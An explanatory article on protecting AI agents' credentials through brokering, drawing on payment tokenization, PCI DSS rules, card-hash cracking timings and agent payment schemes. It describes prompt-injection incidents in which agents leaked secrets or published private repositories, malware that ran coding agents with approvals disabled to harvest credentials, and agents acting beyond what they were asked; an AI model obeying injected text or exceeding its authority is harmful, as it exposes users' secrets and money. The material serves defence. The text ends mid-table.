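# Keeping secrets out of AI agents' reach through tokenization and credential brokering

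## Why AI agents and secrets are a dangerous combination

Credential brokering lets an AI agent use passwords and keys without ever holding them. A separate service, the credential broker, stores them and attaches the right one to each request after it leaves the agent. Tokenization, a similar but older method from the payment industry, keeps card numbers out of shops' computers by giving the shop a stand-in for each number. Both methods protect secrets, which are values that give access or cause harm once disclosed.

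Agents need this protection more than most software does because they can do very little without secrets and spend much of their time reading text that strangers wrote.

### What an agent is and how it logs in

An agent is a language model joined to software that can act. The model itself only takes in and produces text. A program called the harness calls the model, looks in its output for requested actions (such as running a command, opening a page or sending an email), carries them out and returns the results. The text the model receives on each call is its context, which includes the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, the files the agent has opened and the output of the last command. The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness resends the context at every step. Many harnesses also run the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files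 and limited network access, so that a mistake does not affect the rest of the machine.

Most useful work happens on other people's servers, which require callers to identify themselves. Programs reach these servers through an API, an interface for software, and send a credential to prove that they are allowed to act. The credential is often an API key, a long random string that the service issues once and accepts until someone cancels it. It can also be a password or an access token, which a service issues for limited use and usually for a limited time.

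Few agents have credentials of their own. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) writes that coding agents normally inherit whatever credentials are in the developer's environment, such as login keys for servers, GitHub access tokens and cloud accounts. Ganesan also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Of those servers, 88% need credentials and 53% rely on fixed API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard under which a service can issue narrower credentials that expire.

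A customer tells an online shop's AI support agent that a kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, checks the shop's policy and asks the payment company's API for a refund. Its request names the payment and the amount, and carries the shop's API key in a header, a line of information sent with the request. The payment company checks that the key belongs to the shop and issues the refund. It doesn't know who wrote the request or why, and the same key may well work for every other payment the shop has taken.

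### Stolen keys and hijacked agents

This kind of API key is a bearer credential, which means it works for anyone who presents it, with no further proof of identity. Someone who copies the shop's key can issue refunds from another continent, and the payment company will see nothing odd about the calls unless the shop has set extra restrictions.

An outsider can sometimes get the key from an agent by asking for it. A model receives its operator's instructions and the customer's email as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means putting text in material the agent reads to redirect what the agent does. For example, a complaint about a kettle might contain a paragraph, addressed to the agent, that requests the shop's configuration details "for verification". *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in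 the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the research so far that no published defence fully prevents such attacks.

Two incidents in Ganesan's collection show that a hijacked agent can do harm with or without leaking credentials. In 2025, someone planted instructions in a bug report on a public code repository. An agent that read the report then read its user's private repositories and published their contents. The agent's credential never leaked, but it gave access to far more than the task required. A 2026 attack used a crafted title on a proposed code change to hijack several coding agents and make them leak the secrets of the repository they were working on.

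In both cases an outside attacker had compromised the agent and directed its actions. A misaligned agent pursues ends that its operator did not authorise, even without an attacker. For example, a refund agent whose training rewarded happy customers might grant refunds that the shop's policy forbids. This is a practical concern. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model partly because the model was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Screening incoming email for injected instructions does not stop such an agent, and its requests go to the usual address, in the usual format, with a valid key.

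### What happens to a pasted key

Kenney and colleagues divide the exposure of a credential into five stages: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence. The refund agent can go through all five in an afternoon. Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic, and they also tested a vault (a protected store for secrets) that the company sells.

Introduction is the moment a reusable secret enters the system. For example, a test refund fails while a developer is setting up the agent. The quickest fix is to paste the payment company's API key into the chat and tell the agent to try again, so the developer does this and the refund goes through.

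The key then spreads. The harness saves it in the conversation history and sends it to the model's provider with every later step. The execution log records the command that contained it. If the agent has a memory, a set of notes for future sessions, it may save the key there as a useful fact about the payment system. The agent also puts the key in a small script for handling refunds, which the developer adds to the shop's code. When a later request fails, the error message prints the whole request, including the header, into the log and back into the context. All of this can happen without a malfunction, because histories and logs are designed to retain data and nobody designed them to protect secrets.

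This can happen even if the developer never pastes anything. Docker, which sells sandboxes for coding agents, describes a more ordinary route in which an agent asked to connect a service opens the project's settings file to find the key's name and reads the live value into its context as well. The value can then end up in a test file or a published change.

The best evidence on how secrets spread comes from a study of skills, the add-on packages of written instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from a marketplace of 170,226, searched them for secrets and ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox with dummy credentials. They found that 520 skills, about 3% of the sample, leaked secrets. Most of the leaks came from carelessness, mainly debugging lines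 that print a value to the screen, which accounted for 73.5% of all vulnerabilities. Such lines are often harmless in an ordinary program, but agent harnesses feed printed output to the model. A printed key therefore enters the model's context, and anyone who can talk to the agent can try asking for it.

An injected instruction or a simple model error can lead the agent to disclose or misuse one of these idle copies. For example, the agent might include a log extract that contains a secret in its reply to a customer. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) scanned Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 strings that matched the pattern of an API key, in posts and comments from 101 agents. These matches are not confirmed working keys, and some may be examples or fakes.

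In the next stage, execution, someone uses the key for whatever it permits. With the shop's key, they could at least issue refunds, and perhaps access customers' payment records too. The last stage, persistence, is easy to underestimate. Deleting the chat removes one copy of the key but doesn't revoke it, so the key keeps working outside the agent and the shop until somebody does.

### How many secrets leak

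The largest regular count of leaked secrets comes from GitGuardian, which scans public code changes on GitHub, the biggest code-hosting site. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public code during 2025, up 34% on the year before. The company looks for the known formats of particular services' keys, uses a machine-learning classifier for passwords and other strings without a fixed format, and filters out likely false alarms. The total is a count of detections by a company that sells detection tools, and many of the secrets probably no longer worked when they were published. The same report says the number of public code changes grew by 43%, so leaks per change fell slightly. The total rose because people and their agents are writing much more code.

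GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. These files specify which tools an agent's harness should connect to and how to log in to them. GitGuardian partly blames official setup guides, some of which show users how to write keys directly into the file.

The evidence that agents leak more secrets than people do is mixed. In 2025, GitGuardian found a leaked secret in 3.2% of the changes that developers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against 1.5% of all public changes. But the monthly figures in the same report peak in August at 31 secrets per thousand changes and fall to 13 by December, level with the human rate, so the gap was real for part of the year but had closed by the end. The yearly and monthly figures are not fully consistent, since a yearly average of 3.2% cannot be higher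 than the monthly peak of 3.1%. Docker nevertheless repeats the yearly comparison, "twice the baseline", as a settled fact about AI-written code.

In January 2026, GitGuardian retested the leaked secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and 64% still worked. Replacing a key means finding every program that depends on it, and teams that fear breaking something tend to leave the old key active.

A separate dataset shows how many secrets sit on the kinds of machines where coding agents run. GitGuardian analysed secrets that Shai-Hulud 2, a self-spreading piece of malware, had stolen from developers' computers and automated build servers. Across 6,943 machines, it found 33,185 distinct secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret was stored in about eight places on the same machine, and an agent that can read its user's files can read all of those copies.

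### The s1ngularity attack

On August 26, 2025, attackers exploited that access by publishing malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool, on npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. Docker says Nx gets about four million downloads a week. Installing a malicious version ran a program that searched the computer for credentials and uploaded them to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. Security firms named the campaign s1ngularity, after the names of those repositories.

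Credential-stealing malware already existed, but this program also checked whether the victim had a coding agent installed. If so, it started the agent with approval prompts turned off and told it to list files likely to hold secrets. This required no prompt injection or break-in, because the agent was already logged in and could read everything its user could.

GitGuardian (2025) counted 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of the upload repositories, and about half still worked when the company tested them. The agents' share is hard to establish but was probably modest. The malware tried to use AI tools on 366 systems but got the list from only 95. Many tools apparently refused, some stating that the request looked like credential harvesting. These refusals are encouraging, but it would be unwise to rely on them, because a less suspicious request might have worked more often and the malware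 was also running its own search.

Two days later, the attackers used stolen GitHub credentials to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 of these repositories, which exposed another 82,901 secrets. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the security company Wiz, gives a lower count of over 6,700 repositories. It also reports that almost 90% of the stolen GitHub access tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the upload repositories, and that about 5% worked after GitHub revoked them in bulk.

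### Using a secret without holding it

One response is to make agents more careful with the secrets they hold, through training or strict instructions. The s1ngularity refusals suggest that this helps somewhat, but it still depends on the model's judgement each time, and prompt injection targets that judgement.

The alternative is to keep the shop's API key out of the agent's context and sandbox. The key then can't be copied into the history, the logs or the generated script, and an injected email can't get it from the agent. Kenney and colleagues argue that a design of this kind can eliminate introduction and propagation but leaves execution open. An agent without the key can still request a refund that it should not make, and the broker will attach the key to that request as it would to any other. Security engineers have long known the general problem as the confused deputy, in which someone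 without authority induces a program to use its own authority for them. A misaligned agent can misuse the broker in the same way with no outsider involved.

Can an agent use a secret without holding it, and how much safer is that? The payment industry faced the first question long before AI agents existed, because shops needed to use card numbers but could not be trusted to hold them.

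## How payment tokenization keeps card numbers out of merchants' systems

A payment card number identifies an account and is also most of what a thief needs to spend from that account online. Shops may still need to keep the number to refund a purchase, answer a dispute, charge a monthly subscription or recognise a returning customer for a loyalty scheme. So a number entered at checkout tends to end up in the order database, back-office reports, marketing files and the backups of all of these, much as a pasted API key ends up in an agent's history and logs.

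The card brands try to contain this through the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS. Its 12 main requirements apply to every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data. The systems that must meet them, known as a merchant's assessment scope, include every machine that handles card data, every machine with unrestricted connections to one of those, and anything else that could affect the data's security. On a network without internal barriers, that means the whole network. According to *Tokenization Guidance*, a series from the security research firm Securosis, the scope covers a large part of many merchants' computers and sometimes most of them.

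The Council accepts encryption as a way to make stored card numbers unreadable, but a shop that can decrypt the numbers still has them, and an intruder who finds the key can read them too. The Council therefore says that encryption alone is generally not enough to take a system out of scope.

Tokenization goes further, because the shop keeps only a stand-in for the card number, called a payment token. The real number is stored in a vault, which most shops have their payment provider run.

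### From card number to payment token and back

The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Tokenization Guidelines* (2011) break the exchange into four steps. Suppose the customer with the broken kettle originally paid with card 4111 1111 1111 1111, a well-known test number:

1. The shop's checkout program sends the card number and its own credential to the tokenization system.
2. The tokenization system checks the credential. If the check fails, the system logs the attempt and stops.
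3. The system generates a payment token for the card, or finds the one it issued earlier, and records the pair in the vault.
4. The system returns the payment token, perhaps a string like 7aF1Zx118523mw4cwl5x2, and the shop stores it with the order.

Detokenization converts a payment token back into a card number. A program sends the payment token and its own credential to the tokenization system, which checks the credential, looks up the payment token in the vault and returns the card number. If the credential is invalid or the payment token isn't in the vault, the system returns an error and logs the failure.

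A shop that can make this second exchange loses much of the benefit, because an intruder who takes over the requesting program can use it to collect card numbers. The Council advises choosing a system that never returns the number to the shop. When the kettle arrives broken, the shop sends the payment company the payment token and the amount. The company looks up the card inside its own systems and refunds the customer. Disputes and loyalty schemes can work the same way.

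The Council forbids merchants to store a card's verification code or PIN after the bank has approved a payment, even in encrypted form, and it also forbids tokenizing them. Tokenization doesn't protect a card number before it reaches the tokenization system, so the number is still exposed at checkout. For physical shops, the Council suggests adding point-to-point encryption, in which the card reader encrypts the number before the shop's computers receive it.

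The real card numbers still have to be protected. The vault stores all of them with their payment tokens, so the Council calls it the most attractive target in the system and suggests that it may need more protection than PCI DSS requires. The operator should also watch for unusual patterns of requests, and some tokenization systems can slow down or reject such requests.

### Kinds of payment token

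In these examples, the merchant, its bank or a service provider creates the tokens after the customer has presented a real card. The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is the difference between 'acquiring tokens', 'issuer tokens', and 'Payment Tokens'?* calls them acquiring tokens, after the acquirer, the bank that handles a merchant's card payments. Card issuers and card networks also create tokens, but a customer can spend those in place of the card, which raises different risks.

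Acquiring tokens differ mainly in whether and how anyone can recover the card number. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Tokenization Product Security Guidelines* (2015) define a payment token as irreversible if no party can recover the number from it by any means. Some irreversible tokens still allow a comparison. If a customer has lost a receipt, the shop can run the customer's card number through the same one-way calculation and check whether the result matches the token stored with the order. Other irreversible tokens don't allow comparison and are used only to fill a field in old software that won't run without a value in the format of a card number.

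A reversible payment token can be an encrypted card number. The tokenization system then needs to store only the secret key, not the card numbers, but anyone who obtains the key can reverse every payment token made with it, including future ones. Alternatively, the system can pick a random value, which PCI DSS calls an index token, and store it next to the card number in the vault. The card number can't be calculated from this value, so a thief needs the vault itself or the help of someone allowed to query it.

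The Council classifies a product as reversible whenever detokenization is technically possible, even if the owner never intends to permit it. This is sensible, since an intruder might be able to detokenize without the owner's permission.

A payment token can be single-use, standing for one transaction, or multi-use, standing for one card. The tokenization system returns the same multi-use token each time the customer pays with that card, so the shop can recognise a returning customer without knowing the card number. Anyone who steals the order records can also link that customer's purchases by their shared token.

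### What a payment token must not reveal

The Council wants a stolen payment token to be worthless, and its 2015 guidelines define this more exactly by comparing two hypothetical attackers who try to guess digits of a card number from its payment token. Attacker A has a collection of other payment tokens. Attacker B has a collection of other payment tokens paired with their card numbers, and could choose the pairs by naming any card number or payment token and learning its counterpart. Both then receive a payment token that neither has seen. B should have no advantage over A in guessing any digit of its card number.

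The Council gives this only in words, but it is easy to put into symbols. Let *t* be the new payment token, *p* its card number, and *d* any digits of *p* that *t* does not openly repeat. A has seen *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, and B has seen the pairs (*p*₁, *t*₁) to (*p*ₙ, *t*ₙ). The objective is then:

Pr[B guesses *d*, given *t* and (*p*₁, *t*₁), …, (*p*ₙ, *t*ₙ)] ≤ Pr[A guesses *d*, given *t* and *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ]

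Adding the same secret number to every card number would be an insecure way to create payment tokens. Anyone who knew one card number and its token could subtract the card number from the token to find the secret, then recover every other card number from its token. Random tokens from a vault avoid this problem because known pairs of card numbers and tokens carry no useful information about any other card.

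The definition only compares the two attackers with each other, so a scheme that both can break also satisfies it. The 2015 guidelines exclude such schemes with a separate rule that nobody should be able to compute the card number from the payment token alone, from several payment tokens, or from pairs of tokens and card numbers for other cards. This rule matters because a plain hash, a popular substitute for the card number, satisfies the definition but is still very weak.

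### Why a hash can give the card number away

A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length. The same input always produces the same string, and no known calculation recovers the input from the string. Since its first version in 2004, PCI DSS has accepted hashing as a way to make stored card numbers unreadable. Many firms concluded that hashed numbers were safe to copy and export without further protection, according to *How a $1200 Graphics Card Threatens Your PCI DSS Compliance and Security* (Gamey, 2021).

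A thief who cannot reverse the hash of a card number can still guess the number, because there are few possibilities. Merchants commonly keep a truncated number with the first six digits, which identify the issuing bank, and the last four. For a 16-digit card, that leaves six unknown digits, or 1,000,000 candidates.

The last digit of a card number is a check digit, which software uses to catch typing errors with a method called the Luhn check. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. The total for a valid number is a multiple of 10. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, it is 30. Nine out of ten random 16-digit numbers fail this check, so they cannot be real card numbers.

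For any choice of five of the six missing digits, each of the ten possible values for the remaining digit adds a different amount from 0 to 9 to the total. Exactly one of those values makes the total a multiple of 10, so only 100,000 of the 1,000,000 possible combinations are valid.

If a thief has only the truncated number, 100,000 possible full numbers is still reasonable protection, because nothing in the stolen file shows which one is right. But if the file also contains a hash of the full number, the thief can hash each candidate until one matches.

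Gamey timed this on a single graphics card with SHA-256, a standard hash function:

| Digits the attacker knows | Numbers to try | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First six and last four | 1 million | milliseconds |
| First six | 10 billion | about 3 seconds |
| Last four | 1 trillion | about 3 minutes |
| None | 10,000 trillion | 17 to 21 days (estimate) |

Using the Luhn check to skip impossible numbers would shorten these times. An attacker can also hash each guess once and compare it against a whole database. In a second run, Gamey recovered 999 card numbers with the same first six digits in 43 seconds.

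The attack also works outside the laboratory. Sikich's *What Are Keyed Cryptographic Hashes and Why Are They Required* describes an investigation of a card data breach. The security firm had a database of 500,000 orders, each with the last four digits of a card and a SHA-256 hash of the full number. Using about 6,000 common values for the first six digits and a $5,000 server, the firm recovered over 95% of the card numbers within 72 hours.

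The more digits a truncated card number keeps, the fewer possibilities remain for the full number. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *What are acceptable formats for truncation of primary account numbers?*, the card brand Discover requires merchants to remove only four digits from a 16-digit number. That leaves 10,000 candidates, of which 1,000 pass the Luhn check.

One remedy is a salt, a different random string that the software mixes into each hash and usually stores beside it, so a thief has to attack each card separately. Gamey counts careful salting among the safe options, but that seems generous when the truncated number is in the same file, because 100,000 guesses per card is very little work. A keyed hash is better because the software mixes in a secret key that it stores elsewhere, so a thief with only the database cannot test any guess.

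The PCI Security Standards Council has required keyed hashes since 31 March 2025. Merchants who keep both hashed and truncated versions of the same card number must also prevent anyone from matching them. However, the Council's *Do PCI DSS requirements for keyed cryptographic hashing apply to previously hashed* (2023) exempts numbers that a merchant hashed before the deadline. Old marketing files of unkeyed hashes may therefore still exist, and an attacker could read them almost as easily as a list of card numbers.

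### Which systems stay in scope

A thief can't test guesses at a card number against a random payment token without access to the tokenization system. With that access, a thief who knew the truncated number could submit the 100,000 possible card numbers until one returned the multi-use token in the stolen order. This is a good reason to protect tokenization as strictly as detokenization, as the 2011 guidelines do. Any system that can exchange a card number for a payment token, or a payment token for a card number, stays in assessment scope, as do the vault, the rest of the tokenization system and everything connected to them.

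A system that handles only payment tokens may fall out of scope. To qualify, it must be isolated from the vault, the tokenization system and anyone who can redeem its payment tokens. It must hold no credential for any part of the environment where card data sits, and no card data may reach it by another route. If it stored card numbers in the past, someone must check that none are left.

PCI DSS treats a system of any kind as out of scope only if it could not affect the security of card data even if an attacker took it over. This test is demanding, but it is practical because the merchant doesn't need to estimate how likely a break-in is.

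Payment tokenization works only if the merchant can tell tokens from card numbers. Old payment software often expects 16 digits, so some tokenization systems produce 16-digit tokens. In one of the Council's 2015 examples, the card number 4959 0059 0172 1234 becomes 4123 0000 3405 7897, which begins with the same digit and passes the Luhn check. A person cannot tell by looking at such values whether they are tokens or card numbers.

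If the tokenization system broke and began passing real card numbers through, a shop might not notice for months. It would treat its token database as harmless, leave it out of the yearly assessment and protect it only lightly. The Council therefore asks vendors to build in a way to tell tokens from card numbers and to explain it to their customers. A token can start with a letter or with digits that no bank uses, or the software can attach a label that nobody can separate from the value.

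Lane (see below) was not convinced that this solves the problem.

### An unclear boundary

Adrian Lane, an analyst at Securosis, reviewed the 2011 guidelines. Lane (2011) pointed out in *Tokenization Guidance* that merchants usually want each payment token to include some digits of the real card number, which makes tokens and card numbers hard to tell apart with certainty. Lane advised them to stop using payment tokens that preserve part of the card number.

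Lane mainly objected that the Council never makes clear what falls out of scope. In its guidelines, the Council lists objectives for a system to meet, then tells merchants to evaluate every payment token and every system that holds one. Lane argued that the scope will never shrink if the merchant and the auditor must still review everything. Auditors also have a reason to be strict, since they expect to be blamed if something goes wrong.

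In the kettle refund example, the shop's refund program stores only payment tokens and never receives a card number, but it has to log in to the payment company, which also runs the vault. Under a strict reading of the 2011 conditions, that connection and its login credential keep the program in scope, while a looser reading puts it out of scope because nothing it sends will return a card number.

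Lane is right about the wording but goes too far in concluding that scope will never shrink. The Council said that isolated systems with only payment tokens might be out of scope, and reviewing such a system is less work than applying all of PCI DSS to it. SC Media's *PCI Council releases tokenization guidance* reported a plainer test that the Council's Bob Russo gave at the time, under which a payment token is out of scope only if it remains unusable after an attacker compromises it or the system that holds it.

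The Council's later publications have not settled the question of scope. Its 2015 guidelines explicitly do not address it. The Council's *Which types of tokens are addressed by the PCI SSC tokenization documents?* describes both sets of guidelines as guidance only, and the Council runs no programme to check products against the 2015 set. For payment tokens that keep the first and last digits of the card, the Council's *Are truncated Primary Account Numbers (PAN) required to be protected* says an assessor must decide by looking at each merchant's set-up. If someone can reverse such values in the same environment, that is one sign that they belong in scope.

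PCI DSS itself adds little guidance on payment tokens. Version 4.0.1, from June 2024, was still the published version when the PCI Security Standards Council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) invited feedback on it in June and July 2026. The standard lists index tokens among the accepted ways to make a stored card number unreadable. Its chapter on scope discusses encrypted card data at length but has no equivalent passage on payment tokens. Fifteen years after Lane's review, a merchant with a database of payment tokens still has no definite rule and must rely on a sound general test and an assessor's judgement.

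### Evidence on theft and fraud

There are good reasons to expect tokenization to reduce theft from shops' databases, but the effect is harder to measure, and the card networks' own figures measure other outcomes. Inyo's *Payment Tokenization*, a guide from a payments company, repeats Visa's results that fraud rates were 26% lower on average with payment tokens and that banks approved 4.6% more of the payments customers made online or by phone.

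Visa supplies payment tokens, so it has a commercial interest in these numbers. Comparing the two groups of payments also can't show how much of the difference the payment tokens caused, because merchants that adopt them early may be larger and have better fraud checks and more regular customers. The figures cover fraud at the moment of payment, with payment tokens that a customer or shop can spend. They don't measure how many card numbers thieves took from merchants' records.

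Sikich's investigation is independent of the card networks, although the firm sells security assessments, and it bears more directly on theft. It covers one database and has no comparison group, so it cannot be used to estimate a rate for merchants in general. It does show that a weak substitute for a card number can fail badly. If those 500,000 records had held random payment tokens and no hashes, the same server could not have recovered the full card numbers from them, however long it ran.

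A proper test of whether tokenization reduces card theft would count the card numbers stolen from similar merchants before and after they adopted it. The count would need to include thefts from checkout pages as well as databases, because a thief who finds no stored numbers can try to copy card numbers as customers type them.

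## Payment tokens that can be spent, including by AI agents

A thief who steals a randomly generated payment token from a shop's order database learns nothing about the card, but may not need the card number if the token can start a new payment. The PCI Security Standards Council called tokens that can do this "high-value tokens" in its 2011 guidelines and warned that they may be worth as much to an attacker as the card numbers they replace.

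Whether a payment token is high-value depends only on whether someone will accept it as payment, so even a perfectly random token can qualify. The Council asked for extra controls to detect and prevent fraud with these tokens. It said the tokens might stay in assessment scope and told merchants to ask their banks or the card brands for the exact requirements.

### Objections to the 2011 guidelines

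The harshest critic was Shift4, a payment company that had introduced tokenization in 2005 and sat on the Council's working group. According to The Green Sheet's *PCI tokenization guidelines draw much comment* (2011), Shift4 accused the Council of shifting responsibility to banks and assessors, and said assessors would profit from checking products that were obviously secure. *Tokenization and Relevance* (2011), a blog post that took Shift4's side, objected to the idea of a high-value token because, under the original definition, a token had no mathematical relationship to the card number, so nobody needed to ask whether it was valuable. An assessor replied in the comments that the card brands made these decisions and critics should blame them.

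In iTnews' *PCI Council issues tokenization guidance*, Sue Zloth of Merchant Link, another payment security company, agreed that some tokens could be valuable to attackers but said the Council had failed to explain how to protect them. In Zloth's view, a properly built system identifies who is sending a transaction and does not accept a token from just anyone.

Shift4's definition would not have removed the risk, because a thief can spend a random token as easily as any other if shops accept it. Zloth's answer is close to the one the industry adopted. The PCI Security Standards Council now says in *How does PCI DSS apply to EMVCo Payment Tokens?* that anyone who pays with a card network's token must combine it with a one-time code, other restrictions that apply during the payment, or both.

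The PCI Security Standards Council also moved these tokens into a category of their own, and now describes the 2011 guidelines as guidance on acquiring tokens, which shops and their payment companies create. The Council says acquiring tokens cannot start new authorisations but can pay for subscriptions and purchases with a saved card. This distinction seems unclear, because next month's subscription charge is also a new charge. A thief who has only the stored token can't make that charge, since the payment company also requires the shop's API key, but a compromised agent inside the shop may be able to use both the token and the key.

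### How card networks restrict a token

EMVCo, the technical body responsible for the card industry's shared specifications, designed a payment token that customers and shops can spend but thieves mostly can't. EMVCo's *EMV® Payment Tokenisation* (2024) describes this token, which the industry often calls a network token, as replacing the card number all the way from the merchant to the card issuer. Acquiring tokens, by contrast, typically don't travel across the payment networks.

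Suppose the customer with the broken kettle wants to save a card with the shop. EMVCo's *EMV® Payment Tokenisation A Guide to Use Cases* (2023) describes the process in detail, and in outline it works like this:

1. The customer enters the card number. The shop sends it, with the shop's own registered identifier, to a token service provider, which is often the card network itself. The shop doesn't store the number.
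2. The provider asks the card issuer to verify the customer. The issuer may do this silently or contact the customer, for example with a one-time passcode.
3. If the issuer approves, the provider creates a network token, records where it may be used and sends it to the shop.
4. At the next purchase, the shop sends the network token, the amount and its merchant identifier through the usual payment channels.
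5. The provider checks the payment against the token's restrictions and finds the card number. The issuer then approves or declines the payment as it would any other.

The restrictions can cover the device, the merchant and the channel. For instance, a device restriction ties the token to one phone, and a channel restriction might allow online purchases but not payments at a till. For a guest checkout, the provider can also limit the token to one purchase and any later charges the merchant makes as part of it. If someone copies all the kettle shop's network tokens and tries them at another shop, the payments will fail because the merchant identifier will be wrong.

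Another protection is the cryptogram, a short code that is valid for one payment only. In a phone wallet, the phone calculates it from a secret key and the details of the payment:

*c* = *F*(*k*, *d*)

Here *k* is the key, *d* contains details such as the amount and a counter that increases with every payment, and *F* is a function whose output nobody can predict without *k*. The party checking the payment also has the key, so it repeats the calculation and compares the results. A thief who changes the amount would need the key to compute a new cryptogram, and resending the old payment unchanged will fail because the counter has increased. A network token that requires a cryptogram is therefore useless without the key, unlike a card number, which is roughly a bearer credential.

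The cryptogram is optional, however. EMVCo's worked examples for saved cards and guest checkout leave it out and rely on the merchant identifier and the channel. These stop a thief from using the token at another shop, but do little against someone who has taken over the original shop's systems and can send payments under its identifier.

Network tokens are also easy to cancel. If the customer loses a phone, the provider can delete the token on it and issue another for the new phone, without replacing the card. If the bank replaces the card, the provider can link the shop's existing token to the new number. Cancelling a token that belongs to a single phone or shop affects nothing else, unlike cancelling an API key that several programs share.

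### Fraud when a token is first issued

These restrictions protect the cardholder only if the issuer verified the right person in step 2. A thief with a stolen card number can try to add the card to their own phone. If the issuer approves the request, the thief receives a genuine network token tied to that phone. The token produces a valid cryptogram for every purchase, so the thief's purchases pass the token checks.

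Visa (2023) estimated that this type of fraud cost $450 million worldwide in 2022. Its estimate for 2025 is $809 million, about 80% more, based on its own payment and fraud records up to July 2025. Visa publishes both figures to promote a product that scores the risk of requests for new tokens. They are probably a fair guide to the size of the problem, but the increase doesn't necessarily mean that each new token has become riskier, because the use of tokens has grown too. In Asia Pacific alone, "token penetration" rose by five percentage points to 43% in 2025, according to Visa's *Driving fraud down in Asia Pacific*. Visa also credits its scoring product with cutting fraud immediately after a token is issued by more than 30% in that region, excluding India.

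Shopping agents give thieves another place to try this, because each agent that can pay by card needs its own token. The agent programmes therefore depend heavily on verifying the customer when the card is first added.

### How agents pay

The kettle customer has received the refund and now wants a shopping agent to buy a replacement. Pasting the card number into the chat would be as risky as pasting an API key, so card networks and technology companies offer alternatives. These differ in what the agent holds, who enforces its limits, and how anyone can later prove what the customer wanted.

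#### Visa

In Visa Intelligent Commerce, the customer first adds a card in the agent company's app. The app sends the card details to Visa's token service, the issuer verifies the customer, and the customer sets up a passkey, a login key that stays on the customer's device and usually needs a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The agent company then keeps only an identifier for a network token. Visa tells developers that they don't need to store the card number or even the 16-digit token. The card number and security code do pass through the app during setup, so a careful company would collect them in a form that the model can't read.

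To make a purchase, the agent registers an instruction with Visa. According to documentation from Cybersource, a payment company owned by Visa, an instruction can contain spending limits, preferred merchants and product descriptions. Visa has separate fields for a description, an expiry time and the amount above which it should decline a payment. The customer approves the instruction with the passkey.

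The agent then asks for payment credentials for a specific merchant and amount, and enters them in the merchant's checkout form or sends them through the merchant's API. Visa describes checking that the agent's request matches the instruction the customer approved, and that the merchant's charge matches the agent's request. Visa also registers agents and verifies their digital signatures when they ask for credentials. Someone who copied only the token's identifier from a log could therefore do little with it.

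#### Mastercard

Mastercard's Agent Pay programme gives the agent an "agentic token", which Mastercard describes as a secure cryptographic credential. Mastercard says that only verified agents can start transactions. The payment includes data on the customer's intent, such as the contents of the basket, the transaction limits and how long the permission is valid. According to Eco, a company that writes about payment technology, Mastercard binds the token to a spending ceiling, merchant categories and an expiry date set by the customer, and its network checks these limits before approving a payment. Customers authorise their agents with passkeys, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard and PayPal Make Trust the Core of Agentic Commerce*.

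Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent, which creates a tamper-resistant record of who the customer is, what the customer authorised and what the agent did. The Paypers reports that customers, merchants and card issuers can consult this record in a dispute.

Some agentic tokens are less restricted than the kettle shop's saved-card token. In American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, the payment company Stripe says it can obtain tokens from Visa or Mastercard that an agent can use with many sellers, within the limits of what the customer wanted. Another American Banker article argues that a token any retailer accepts has universal value and therefore universal risk, which is the old problem of high-value tokens. A shopping agent that compares prices across the web needs a token that works at more than one shop, so its safety depends much more on the customer's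 instruction and on how strictly the network enforces that instruction.

#### Google

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) mainly standardises how a customer's consent is proved. The customer gives permission through a mandate, a digitally signed statement that travels with the transaction. The merchant, the payment company and the card issuer can each check the signature without relying on a single card network.

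An intent mandate lets the agent make a purchase by itself within stated limits. A cart mandate records the customer's approval of one specific basket. If the agent buys the wrong kettle, a signed intent mandate proves that the customer wanted a kettle for up to $100, while a signed cart mandate proves that the customer agreed to buy that particular kettle at that price.

#### Stripe and OpenAI

Stripe and OpenAI use a shared payment token in their Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard for purchases through agents such as ChatGPT. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes it as a limited reference to a payment method stored in the agent's Stripe account. The "agent" in this description is the company or application that holds the account, and the model need not see the token, the payment method or the account.

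When the customer is ready to buy, the agent asks Stripe to create a shared payment token for one seller and gives it to that seller. The seller uses the token to charge the customer through Stripe and never receives the card number. Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* requires a currency and a maximum amount but makes the expiry time optional. In one code sample, Stripe sets the maximum to $100. The agent can cancel the token until the seller uses it. Stripe also gives the seller risk scores, including the likelihood that the card is stolen or that a bot is using it.

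Stripe enforces the token's maximum, but the agent chooses it, normally to match the order total. If a hijacked agent fills the basket with $900 of goods, the token may well be for $900. The limit is therefore useful against a seller who tries to overcharge, but much weaker against a hijacked agent. The agent's operator can fix this by having ordinary software compare each order with a limit set by the customer, which the model can't change.

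| Programme | What the agent holds | Main limits | Who checks them | Proof of the customer's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | A token identifier, then credentials for one purchase | Merchant, amount, expiry | Visa | Passkey approval of an instruction |
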